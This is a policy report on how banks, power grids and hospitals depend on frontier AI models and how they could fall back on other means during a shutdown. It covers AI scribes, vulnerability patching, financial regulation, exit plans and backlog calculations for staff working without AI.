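Hospitals have practised working without computers since they first gave up paper. They call any period without the record system downtime, and they schedule some of it themselves for software upgrades. The details vary, but the procedure usually goes like this:

1. A manager declares downtime, and staff start writing notes, orders and drug charts on printed forms.
2. Staff look up allergies, current drugs and recent results in a read-only copy of the records on designated computers.
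3. People phone or carry orders and results between the wards, the laboratory and the pharmacy.
4. When the system returns, staff enter the most important information first, such as the doses they have given, and scan or copy the rest.

A shutdown of frontier models would disrupt a hospital much less than an outage of its record system. The record system would still work, so staff would not need paper charts, and doctors who lost their AI scribe would type their notes into it themselves. A hospital that can operate for an afternoon without any records can also operate that long without AI-drafted notes.

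Downtime procedures are weaker evidence that a hospital could cope with a long shutdown. Hospitals design them for hours or days, and during a long failure they often postpone surgery and send ambulances elsewhere. Getting through such a failure shows that a hospital can keep its patients alive with a reduced workload, but not that it could see its usual number of patients for six months without an AI scribe.

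Failures can also be hard to notice. A blank screen is obvious, but if a risk score stops updating while the rest of the system runs normally, the absence of alerts looks the same as a ward full of stable patients. Somebody has to monitor whether the score is running and tell the nurses when it isn't. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy and 79% evaluated or monitored some after installing them, which suggests that many hospitals have people who could do this monitoring.

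### Whether the rules mention AI

The main American rule on hospital contingency plans is the security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the 1996 law best known for medical privacy. It requires hospitals to back up electronic patient data and to have plans for restoring it and for protecting it while they operate in an emergency. Hospitals must also consider testing these plans and ranking their applications by how critical they are. If a hospital documents why either step would not be reasonable for it, it may substitute an equivalent measure or skip the step entirely.

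None of these requirements mentions AI. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care*, a 2026 letter to the US health department, argues that HIPAA already covers AI along with other health technology. This is true for patient data, but a note-writing assistant can stop working without losing or exposing any data, so a hospital could comply fully and still have no plan for such an outage. The natural place for that plan would be the ranking of applications, which is among the steps a hospital may be able to skip.

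In January 2025 the health department proposed a stricter version of the rule that would make the ranking compulsory and require procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. In its commentary on the proposal, the department says hospitals should include AI software in their inventories if it handles patient data. The 72-hour target suits a cyberattack, after which a hospital can rebuild its own systems, but it wouldn't help if the owner of a model the hospital uses withdrew it.

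Other requirements come closer to patient care. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, expects hospitals to rehearse their emergency plans twice a year. One of ONC's SAFER guides, which are checklists for keeping record systems safe, covers paper forms, read-only copies and training for downtime. A hospital could include the loss of an AI tool in its emergency exercises or its downtime plans, but the exercise rules largely let it choose the scenario, and fires and storms are more familiar.

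In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI. HIT Consultant (2026) calls it the first built specifically for US healthcare organisations. Its standards cover five areas, including governance. Because hospitals choose whether to apply, the certification will mostly provide information about those that already manage their AI carefully.

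### How much time AI scribes save

If clinicians lost their AI scribes, they would have to take back roughly the amount of work the scribes had been saving them. The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026), followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres and compared changes in working time between the 1,809 who got a scribe and the rest. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, those with a scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation, a fall of about 10%. They also saw one extra patient every two weeks. Their work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly.

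For a doctor who sees 20 patients in those eight hours, saving 16 minutes means saving 48 seconds per patient. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found much larger savings in simulated visits, partly because clinicians in actual practice often leave the scribe off. Those who used it in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes and saw about one extra patient a week.

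*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial, also found modest effects. It assigned 238 doctors to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of working for two months. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while those with DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Doctors turned the scribes on in only about 30% of visits, so the trial measures the effect of having a scribe available more than the effect of using one. Doctors in both scribe groups reported less exhaustion, but also said the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors.

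*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a 2026 comparison of past visits, found that a scribe saved emergency doctors 73 seconds per patient, or about 24 minutes over a 20-patient shift. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* found that clinicians with a scribe spent half a minute less on each note than before and finished their records a median of 17 hours after the appointment instead of 24. Clinics were coping with next-day notes both before and after they had the scribe, which suggests they could tolerate some delay if the scribe stopped working.

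### A convenience or a condition of the timetable

These results fit the view that AI note-writing is a convenience. Doctors wrote their own notes until about 2023, most still know how, and losing the tool would add about 15 minutes of work a day for the average user. The extra visits in the *JAMA* study came to 1.7%, or about 490 of roughly 29,000 weekly visits among 1,000 clinicians with scribes, and a hospital could easily lose more appointments than that in a week when many staff have flu.

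The opposite view is that hospitals will come to rely on the AI scribe in their planning. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) covers a survey of 120 American health systems. The head of the firm that ran the survey says they are adopting AI to deal with staff shortages and financial pressure. In Europe, 92% of the countries that responded to WHO/Europe gave workforce pressure as a reason for using AI. A hospital that buys a scribe because it can't hire enough people has a motive to use the time saved for more appointments.

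Suppose a clinic shortens its appointments from 20 minutes to 18 after its doctors get a scribe. Each doctor can then see 26 patients in an eight-hour day instead of 24. If the scribe stops working and appointments take 20 minutes again, 26 patients need 520 minutes, so the doctor finishes 40 minutes late or sends two patients home. The clinic can return to 20-minute slots for new bookings, but the next few weeks are already booked at 18 minutes. After that, its capacity is 8% lower than with the scribe and the same as before the scribe arrived, unless it has also let staff go in the meantime.

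There is little sign that clinics had widely reorganised their timetables around AI scribes by August 2025, when the *JAMA* study's data end. Rotenstein said that clinicians were probably spending the time they saved on messages, charts and other work for patients, according to Becker's ASC Review's *AI scribes underdeliver on cutting down after hours charting*. If so, clinics depend on the scribes less than they would with a shorter timetable, because a doctor can put off reviewing a chart more easily than cancel an appointment. But clinicians at four of the study's five centres chose whether to use the scribe, so those who did may not be typical. All five were academic centres, whose timetables may differ from those of a busy private clinic. An average can also hide a few clinics that have already reorganised.

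On present evidence, the tool is therefore probably a convenience for most clinics, though this could change quickly. A hospital group could check using its existing records, by comparing appointment lengths, visits per session and the number of typists and human scribes before and after it introduced the tool. Suppliers also have useful data on how much clinicians edit the drafts. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) used one product's logs to study these edits among 1,295 European clinicians. Clinicians who accept nearly every draft unchanged may be out of practice at writing notes, which is unlikely for those who rewrite half of each draft.

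Residents, qualified doctors still training in a specialty, saved 94 minutes of documentation per eight-hour day with a scribe, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. Only 37 residents in the *JAMA* study had a scribe, so the figure is uncertain, but even half that time would be hard to find in a shift if the scribe became unavailable. The researchers noted that doctors learn partly by writing notes. A resident who had trained with a scribe might never have written full notes at the speed of a normal clinic, so a shutdown could be harder for them than for older colleagues, who would be returning to a familiar task.

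## Software maintenance and cyber defence in all three sectors

A payment system may contain no AI and still depend on a frontier model, because the engineers who maintain it use an AI coding assistant built on one to write and repair its code. The same can be true of a grid operator's dispatch program or a hospital's record system. An inventory of AI in front-line tasks would miss this dependence in all three sectors.

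Code written by a model keeps running without the model, so payments would go through as usual on the first day of a model service shutdown. Problems would start when staff had to change the system, perhaps to close a security hole, and none of them had read the code closely. Security tools that call a frontier model, such as an assistant that sorts alarms, would stop at once, but older tools that use predictive AI to flag unusual network traffic would keep working.

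No good figures seem to exist for how much of this code AI writes in any of the three sectors. The operations and IT systems in the Bank of England's 2026 survey probably include many coding assistants, but the published accounts don't count them separately. Hospitals and utilities buy most of their software, so they depend on whatever tools their suppliers' engineers use. A hospital might ask its record-system vendor which model drafts messages to patients, but not which one helps repair the record system.

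### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Fixing security flaws is the most urgent maintenance, and frontier models have changed some steps of that work much more than others. The evidence is best for the first step, and the other rows are judgements based on how such tools usually work.

| Step | What frontier models do | What happens in a service shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Search large programs, sometimes finding flaws that people had missed for years | Specialists and older scanning tools continue, more slowly |
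| Rank it by urgency | Help sort long lists | Staff apply fixed criteria by hand |
| Write the fix | Draft new code for an engineer to review | Engineers write it, if they know the program |
| Test the fix | Write and run some of the tests | Staff do more of the testing, or test less |
| Install it | Little | Little changes, as ordinary software distributes the fix |

Finding software flaws used to be slow work for a small number of specialists. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes models that can find unknown flaws in all the major operating systems. Their developers had mainly trained them to write good code, and the models became good at finding flaws as a result. A government would therefore find it hard to withdraw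 this ability while keeping coding assistants running, because the same model provides both.

Anthropic and OpenAI first offered their strongest security models only to selected organisations, through the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The aim was to let these organisations repair important software before attackers had equally capable tools.

As more software flaws are found, operators have more fixes, or patches, to install. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, notes that companies such as Microsoft are issuing more patches, though by September nobody had seen widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws. By custom, a supplier often gets up to 90 days to prepare a patch before anyone publishes the flaw, and attackers have usually needed some time after publication to exploit it. The ESRB warns that the latest models could cut the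 time attackers need from weeks to hours, which would leave operators less time to install the patch.

Most organisations were too slow even for the old deadlines. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA knew attackers were using, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. These figures cover all kinds of organisation and predate the models of spring 2026, so they are a baseline and can't show what AI has changed.

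In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to rank security flaws by risk. The directive uses four criteria: whether the affected system faces the internet, whether an attack can be fully automated, whether it would give the attacker control of the system, and whether attackers are already using the flaw. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, but they can leave many others until the next upgrade. At one large agency, 60% of flaws could wait for the upgrade and only 1% would fall under the three-day deadline. CyberScoop reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, said on LinkedIn that such deadlines would be frequent and that more than a hundred agencies might not meet them.

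A hypothetical bank shows how these pressures create a dependence on AI. The bank learns of 1,000 flaws a month, of which ten (1%) are urgent. Each urgent fix takes six days of staff time, so three people can keep up. Then AI-assisted searches triple the number of flaws. Handling the 30 urgent ones would take nine people, but the bank buys AI tools that halve the work and employs five. If frontier models become unavailable, those five can complete only about 16 urgent fixes a month, and nearly half of the 30 will miss their deadline. A shutdown would also slow the discovery of new flaws, which would eventually reduce the workload, but in the first weeks suppliers would still be publishing fixes for flaws that AI had found earlier.

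The bank could instead skip some of the testing, but the Financial Stability Board warned in June 2026 that patching "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed". As an example, the ESRB cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5 billion or more even though no attacker was involved.

### How financial authorities encourage adoption

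On 7 July 2026 the ECB wrote to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan. Its short-term priorities for the banks were to patch faster and in greater volume, to improve monitoring and "AI-enabled defensive capabilities", and to check that their supplier management was still good enough.

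The letter suggests using AI tools for scanning "where appropriate", after assessing their risks and with human oversight, but it doesn't require anyone to buy a frontier model. Still, a bank that has to handle many more patches, and tell its supervisor how, will find AI an obvious answer. Many banks are also starting from a weak position. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders.

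The ECB also asks banks to consider whether they have enough IT staff, and to rehearse for attacks and cloud service failures. It doesn't mention rehearsing for the loss of AI tools. To give banks time for this work, it postponed its yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. The delay is sensible, but banks may adopt these tools some months before supervisors next collect comparable data.

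On 28 August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), sent the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). The FSB's summary of the letter calls cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier models, and gives as much space to the dangers of borrowed money in overvalued markets. Some coverage made the broader claim that Bailey considered AI-related cyber risk the most immediate concern for the whole financial system.

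Bailey asked firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as Martin quotes the letter. They should be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. Bailey had cyberattacks in mind, but a service shutdown would also hit many firms at once through a technology they share. A bank whose engineers can rebuild its systems only with an AI assistant would struggle to recover from an attack during a shutdown.

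The FSB is also studying how financial firms can safely use frontier models for defence. Any guidance that results will probably increase their use.

### Energy and health

Power companies and hospitals seem to have received no equivalent of the ECB's letter. The closest US measure is CISA's directive, which binds only federal agencies. CISA has "strongly encouraged" the owners of other critical infrastructure to adopt the same measures, according to AFCEA, a defence and security technology association. CISA has not asked them to report whether they do.

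Some pressure will reach operators through their suppliers. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules compulsory from 7 December 2026. A cloud company that has to patch its federal systems faster may do the same for the hospitals it serves, although many cloud companies run their federal services separately. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned every sector that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence within months.

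Three days would be a drastic change for a control room. NERC's security standard has long given power companies 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk. They need some of that time because an operator can't restart control software in the middle of a heatwave. Hospitals usually can't repair the software in a scanner or an infusion pump themselves, so they have to wait for the manufacturer. AI could help the manufacturer write the patch sooner, but taking the scanner out of use for an afternoon to install it could be just as hard as before.

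Operators' security therefore depends more on a few suppliers than on their own preparations. In a note for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that the main concern for financial stability is how widely AI can spread trouble through common technologies, more than any new type of attack. Grids and hospitals run much of the same software as banks. If a supplier's engineers could no longer produce patches quickly, thousands of operators would be exposed to the same flaw, including those that had never used a frontier model.

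### Would defenders lose more than attackers?

Many security specialists think a shutdown would help attackers, who would keep models that nobody can switch off. Security leaders made part of this argument in June 2026 in the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. They were protesting a US government order of 12 June that required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to be sure of complying (Poireault 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). The letter began with 54 signatures and soon had nearly 150 (Axios 2026, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*).

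The signatories reasoned that programmers and security teams need AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Attackers can download Chinese open-weight models that are only months behind the best American ones, so withdrawing the best models takes them from defenders while leaving attackers with something nearly as good. In SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, added that policies bind defenders but not attackers.

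Many of the signatories run or work for security companies, some of which presumably build products on these models. Their argument also applies less well to the June order than to a general service shutdown. They pointed out that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all do what had alarmed the government. If so, defenders could have switched to one of them. In a general service shutdown, the American alternatives would be gone too, and attackers and defenders would both have to rely on open-weight models. An attacker can start using one immediately, while a bank has to assess it first and may have a policy against Chinese models.

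*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), a special feature in the ECB's November review, provides evidence that open models are close to the most advanced ones. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), Chinese models matched Anthropic's Mythos on simpler security tests four months after its release in April, but only the most advanced models could do the harder tests. The feature's records of past attacks are less useful because they omit many financially motivated ransomware attacks, and broader inclusion rules since February 2023 may explain part of the recent rise.

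The ECB feature and the ESRB both expect AI to favour attackers in the near term. The ESRB argues that defenders can't make full use of the models because they have to test changes, keep services running and wait for suppliers. This forecast could be used to support either the open letter or a shutdown. If frontier models help attackers more than defenders, taking them from both sides should narrow the gap. It would widen the gap only if attackers could replace most of what they lost.

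Supporters of a shutdown can reply that it would remove the strongest attack tools. In a simulated attack on a company network, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average, while the latest ones could complete all of them. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter, told Axios that only Anthropic's Mythos models could carry out attacks fully autonomously (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). But Anthropic had restricted those models to vetted users, so most attackers had no access to them anyway, which weakens the reply. The benefit would also shrink as open-weight models improved, unless the shutdown stopped developers everywhere from training better ones.

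Patches that operators have already installed would remain after a sudden shutdown, but Verizon's figures suggest that many have not been installed. The median time for a full fix is 43 days, and most flaws are not fully fixed at all, so operators would be left with many known flaws. New versions of software also bring new flaws, so the protection from existing patches would weaken over the following years.

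Governments could also exempt trusted defenders. Glasswing and Daybreak show that developers can limit a model to chosen organisations. In practice, exemptions have been unreliable. The June suspension also covered Glasswing's vetted members, and the ESRB still described the programme as effectively halted in July. Even parts of the National Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting the US government's most sensitive networks, lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). European institutions got access later than American ones, and some EU countries never got it.

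An exemption would probably work best if it covered software suppliers and the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source code. A small hospital has no use for a model that finds flaws in an operating system, but it benefits when the maker of that system has one. However, an exempted model would still be running, which may be acceptable if the government fears misuse by outsiders but not if it fears the model itself.

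A planned shutdown seems much less dangerous for cyber defence than an abrupt one. With months of notice, suppliers could work through their lists of known flaws and operators could move to other tools, though attackers with access to the models could also use them during that time. A halt to training or releases would let defenders keep everything they use now.

### Measuring the dependence

The ECB plans to compare the action plans that banks submitted in October and share its conclusions with them. The comparison could show early on how many banks rely on frontier models for patching. The postponed questionnaire could ask for numbers, three of which would be especially useful. Utilities or hospitals could collect the same three in the same way.

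The simplest measure is the share of code changes made with AI. Most software teams keep a log of every change and who made it, and could add a label for AI. They would need a rule for when to apply the label, because accepting a suggested line is very different from letting an agent write a whole program. A count of changes is better than a count of lines, since one line in the program that settles payments can matter more than 10,000 lines of tests. The share should cover only systems that critical operations need, because a bank could report that 60% of its code changes are made with AI when the figure for its payment system is 5%, or the reverse.

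A bank can estimate how much losing AI would slow its patching by comparing patch times with and without it. For a month, the bank could assign routine patches at random to staff with AI and staff without it, then record how long each step took and how many patches caused faults. Past patches are a less reliable comparison because staff may have given the AI the easy ones. Suppose a patch for the bank's own software takes 14 days without AI: one to rank the flaw, two to write the fix, seven to test it and four to wait for a quiet night. A model that writes the fix in an hour saves about two days, so losing it would make little difference, but if the flaw had to be patched within three days, those two days would be most of the time available.

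Staff who can maintain AI-written code are the hardest to count. Job titles won't identify them, but a manager could pick 20 recent AI-written changes to a critical system and ask engineers to modify each one within a working day, with the AI assistant turned off. The useful result is the number of people who succeed on each system. If only one person can repair the program that schedules power stations, nobody can repair it while that person is on holiday, which would be a much bigger problem during a shutdown.

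For software they buy, operators would have to get all three numbers from the supplier. The ECB already expects banks to understand how prepared their suppliers are for faster patching. When a bank asks a supplier about this, it could also ask how long a patch would take if the supplier's engineers had to write it without AI.

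## Testing whether a fallback would hold

Most operators can name something they would do if an AI system stopped. A bank's analysts would read the alerts themselves, and a nurse would add up a simpler risk score. It is harder to say whether they could keep this up for a week at normal volume, but an operator can find out before anything fails. The same procedure works for a bank, a hospital or a power company, and it takes one integration at a time:

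1. State how many cases arrive on a normal day and on a busy one, and the longest delay and highest error rate the service can accept.
2. List the possible fallbacks and cross out any that need a frontier model.
3. Check that each remaining fallback is ready to use.
4. Calculate how long it could keep up with the work.
5. Turn the AI off for some real cases and measure speed and mistakes.
6. Repeat the test when the staff, the volume or the AI changes.

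Operators can usually do step 5 safely by keeping the AI running but showing its output only to a supervisor, who steps in if the staff miss something serious. Testing a random tenth of the cases is enough to start with, and gives a fair measure of how long each case takes. A sample like this doesn't show how people cope with a growing queue at the end of a long shift, so the operator should eventually test whole shifts, including a night shift.

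### Five kinds of fallback

The table covers a service shutdown. The last column is a judgement about where each fallback is most likely to let the operator down.

| Fallback | Example | Available in a service shutdown? | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Analysts investigate money-laundering alerts from the original records | Yes | Too few of them, or out of practice |
| Fixed rules or an older model | Nurses use an early-warning score they can add up by hand | Yes, unless it shares a data centre that powers down | Nobody has maintained it since the new system arrived |
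| Another supplier | A bank sends its requests to a competing developer's model | No, if the shutdown covers both | Looks independent but isn't |
| Open-weight model on local machines | A utility runs its alarm assistant on its own computer | Usually, if the terms of the halt allow it | Nobody has tested it on this task |
| Suspending the task | A grid operator postpones maintenance requests | Yes | The postponed work becomes urgent |

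For each fallback, the operator should check that it is written down, staffed, covered by training, large enough, quick to start and rehearsed. Staff must be able to open the instructions while the AI is off, so the instructions shouldn't be available only through the company's chatbot. A fallback is staffed only if the people it needs are on the current rota. If a bank has also promised its 40 trained analysts to three other emergency plans, it has far fewer than 40 available for this one.

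An open-weight model needs the same checks as a team of people. Somebody has to know how to start it, and its capacity is the number of requests it can handle in the busiest hour. Suspending a task also takes preparation. A manager must have the authority to do it, and staff need to know which cases to take first when work resumes.

Rehearsal is the check operators are most likely to have already done, though for a different failure. Grid operators test backup control centres and hospitals practise working on paper, but neither exercise has to include the loss of an AI tool.

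### Impact tolerances in Britain

An operator has to decide how much delay is acceptable before it can calculate how long a fallback would last. British financial firms have already had to do this for their main services by setting an impact tolerance, the longest disruption to a service that its operator or regulator accepts. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) places the limit at the point where further disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. Firms must express the limit as a length of time and may add other measures, such as the number of customers affected.

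The rules took effect in March 2022. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to map what each important service depends on and test whether they could stay within its tolerance in "severe but plausible" disruptions. They must reassess this every year. Supervisors review the tolerances, the test results and the plans for fixing weaknesses, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*.

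A tolerance applies to the service, whatever technology the firm uses to provide it. If every payment at a bank passes through a step that uses a frontier model, the bank should include the model in its map of the service and test for its loss, even though the rules don't single out AI. But firms choose their own scenarios, and a bank might decide that a government order withdrawing a model is too unlikely to test. That decision would be difficult to defend after the US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models. The FCA had already warned in March that scenarios which once seemed implausible may now be more likely.

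The quality of the tests varies. The FCA recognised that many firms would find it hard to stay within their tolerances during a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier. HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*, a law firm's summary of the detailed findings, reports that some firms said they could recover from every scenario but did not show that the scenarios they tested were severe enough. Others reported few or no weaknesses, with little evidence that they had looked properly.

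The FCA also criticised maps that cover technology but leave out people, buildings and processes. This omission is serious for AI because people are often the fallback. Some firms did better by recording recovery times and workarounds, and by deliberately testing scenarios that would breach their tolerances. HFW gives no numbers for these findings, so it isn't clear whether weak testing is common.

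### Exit plans under DORA

The European Union's DORA addresses fallbacks through firms' contracts with suppliers. If a digital service supports a critical or important function, the firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of service to customers. It must document, test and review an exit plan, and identify alternatives, either at another supplier or in-house. DORA separately requires contingency measures to keep the business going if the supplier fails.

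More detailed EU rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Exit from and termination of the contractual arrangements*, require firms to plan for persistent interruptions and for a contract that ends unexpectedly. The plan must be feasible and based on plausible scenarios. Read literally, the rules cover a developer that withdraws its model overnight.

Much of the protection is designed for a more orderly departure, though. Contracts for important services must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the customer moves elsewhere. This helps a bank in a dispute with its supplier, but a developer that obeys a shutdown order can't keep serving customers for the six months its contract may promise. The bank would need its contingency measures on the first day, and could carry out its exit plan later only if it had an alternative to move to.

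FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* distinguishes exit testing from disaster recovery testing. In a typical recovery test, the bank restores its service after a failure while the supplier is still there, so passing is no evidence that the bank could manage without the supplier. Some firms may not have reached the point of testing. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* relays the view of a vendor, Copla, that most institutions think a right to terminate the contract satisfies the rules. Copla presumably benefits if firms worry about this, so its claim about "most" institutions needs better evidence.

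ECB data suggest that banks would find it harder to replace a supplier than the legal requirement implies. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced to external suppliers were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of that 82%, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. A bank would therefore struggle to do either for about 78% of all these outsourced functions (0.82 × 0.95).

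Those figures cover all kinds of outsourcing at the end of 2023, a year before DORA applied. Renting a language model to summarise documents is probably easier to undo than outsourcing a core banking system. But Tuominen (2026), in *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks*, wrote that some banks were still behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for business continuity, and that ECB inspectors would check on site. Machado (2026), another member of the ECB's supervisory board, listed exit strategies and dependence on a single vendor among the concerns about generative AI in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, because banks often get it from a few large suppliers.

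### How long the staff could keep up

Suppose *L* cases arrive each day and staff without AI can complete *C* of them, where *C* is less than *L*. The backlog grows by *L* − *C* cases a day, so after *t* days it contains (*L* − *C*) × *t* cases. A new case has to wait for staff to clear all of those, which takes (*L* − *C*) × *t* ÷ *C* days. If the service can accept a delay of *T* days, the newest case waits too long once

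*t* > *T* × *C* ÷ (*L* − *C*)

A bank's money-laundering team might get 1,000 alerts a day and have 40 analysts who can each clear 12 a day without AI, or 480 in total. The backlog would then grow by 520 alerts a day. If the bank accepts a delay of one day, the fallback fails when the backlog passes 480 alerts, which takes 480 ÷ 520, or about 0.9 days. If the team could clear 900 alerts a day, not quite twice as many, the fallback would last 900 ÷ 100, or nine days, almost ten times as long.

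The formula assumes that alerts arrive at a steady rate, that staff take them in order, and that nothing is waiting when the AI stops. It also assumes that the analysts keep up the same pace. Real conditions will often be worse:

| Conditions for the team of 40 | Time until new alerts wait more than a day |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.9 days |
| Four analysts are off sick | 0.8 days |
| 1,200 alerts arrive a day | 0.7 days |
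| 200 alerts are already waiting | 0.5 days |

Taking urgent cases first helps if staff can recognise them. If 50 of the 1,000 daily alerts are urgent, the analysts can deal with all 50 promptly, and the other 950 reach the one-day limit after about 0.8 days. But if the AI previously sorted the alerts, the analysts may not know which 50 to start with.

Recovery takes time as well. After nine days at a capacity of 900 alerts a day, the bank has a backlog of 900. If the AI then returns and the team can clear 1,100 a day, catching up takes another nine days. Customers whose payments the bank is holding will notice the delay.

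A bank can also use the formula to decide how many analysts to keep. To last *D* days, it needs a capacity of at least *L* × *D* ÷ (*T* + *D*). For 30 days with a one-day tolerance, that is 968 alerts a day, or 81 analysts handling 12 each. In a long shutdown, a fallback therefore has to handle nearly the full volume unless the bank accepts longer delays or reduces the number of alerts. Raising the alert threshold would reduce the number, but the bank would miss some crimes, and the regulator might not allow the change.

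### Why a second supplier may not help

Engineers normally protect a service by adding a second one. If each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). One service alone would be down for about 88 hours a year, and both would be down together for about 53 minutes.

The calculation assumes that the two suppliers fail independently, but a government order could shut down both at once. If governments imposed one 30-day shutdown of frontier models in ten years, both suppliers would be unavailable for about 0.8% of that decade, roughly 80 times as long as the calculation predicts. This is a common-mode failure, like the loss of a forecast supplier that serves both a grid's main control centre and its backup. Adding a third or fourth frontier developer wouldn't shorten the outage, because the order would cover them too.

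A second supplier is still useful for ordinary failures. Almost a third of the major IT incidents EU financial firms reported in 2025 involved third-party failures, according to PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality*. In many such cases, a competitor would still be running, but it doesn't count as protection against a halt.

Besides a government, two suppliers may share something less obvious, such as a cloud provider or the model underlying their products. The ECB found that outsourcing contracts had four subcontractors on average, so a bank that compares only the names on its contracts can easily miss a shared subcontractor. To test a pair of suppliers, the operator should look for any single event that would stop both, such as a court order, a broken network connection or a failure of the staff login system.

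A supplier's location matters for the same reason. The share of banks' critical IT contracts that went to external suppliers outside the EU, mainly in Britain, the United States and India, rose from 22% to 27% in a year. The ECB (2025) warned that heavy dependence on such suppliers could leave banks exposed if geopolitical tensions disrupted their services. The same tensions could disrupt two American developers at once, so a European bank can't treat them as fully independent, even if they share no data centres.

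### What would still run

Most shutdowns of frontier AI would not affect fixed rules or older predictive models. Operators often still have one of these from before the current system, but it may no longer work. For example, if a bank has since changed how it records transactions, the old program could reject the new records or, worse, misread them. Running the old program on last week's cases would reveal such problems in an afternoon.

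An open-weight model is the closest substitute for a rented frontier model, because the operator can keep a copy of the weights on its own machines. In late 2026, the best open models were some months behind the leading closed ones. The gap depends on the task, and in the security tests Wendelborn described, it was wider on harder tasks.

For many integrations, a lag of some months is tolerable. A bank that introduced an alert-summarising tool two years ago was satisfied with the models available then, which today's open-weight models have probably overtaken. The bank can check by giving an open-weight model a few hundred past alerts and comparing the results with the summaries it kept. Newer integrations are more of a problem, especially agents that work through long tasks by themselves, since a bank may have adopted them only because the latest model made them possible.

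An operator needs machines to run the weights on. At the 2025 price in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, eight top-end chips would cost about $250,000, before electricity and staff. Smaller models need less hardware. An operator that waits for the shutdown before buying would be competing with many other buyers, and rented machines could be in a data centre that has to power down.

An operator may have a working copy of a model but not be allowed to use it. The FSB notes that some developers publish a model's weights but restrict how people may use it, so a bank should read the licence before relying on the model. A government could also forbid anyone to run models above a certain capability, and a regulated bank or hospital could then hardly use its copy.

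Switching to another model also takes longer than downloading it. According to FinTech Global, the work of leaving a supplier includes moving data, redesigning controls, getting security approval again and running the old and new services side by side. With a language model, staff also have to rewrite the prompts, the instructions the software sends with each request. A prompt that makes one model return a list may make another return paragraphs that the bank's software can't read.

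For the bank with 1,000 alerts a day, the work might look like this:

| Step | Working days |
|---|---|
| Connect the new model and rewrite the prompts | 3 |
| Two reviewers check its answers on 500 past alerts, at 50 each a day | 5 |
| Obtain security and risk approval | 10 |
| Run it alongside the analysts | 5 |
| Total | 23 |

In a shutdown, the old model is not available for comparison, so the last step uses the analysts' decisions instead. The bank could skip some checks in an emergency, but hurried changes often cause problems. According to Tuominen, changes to IT systems were the root cause of 38% of the major incidents banks reported in 2025.

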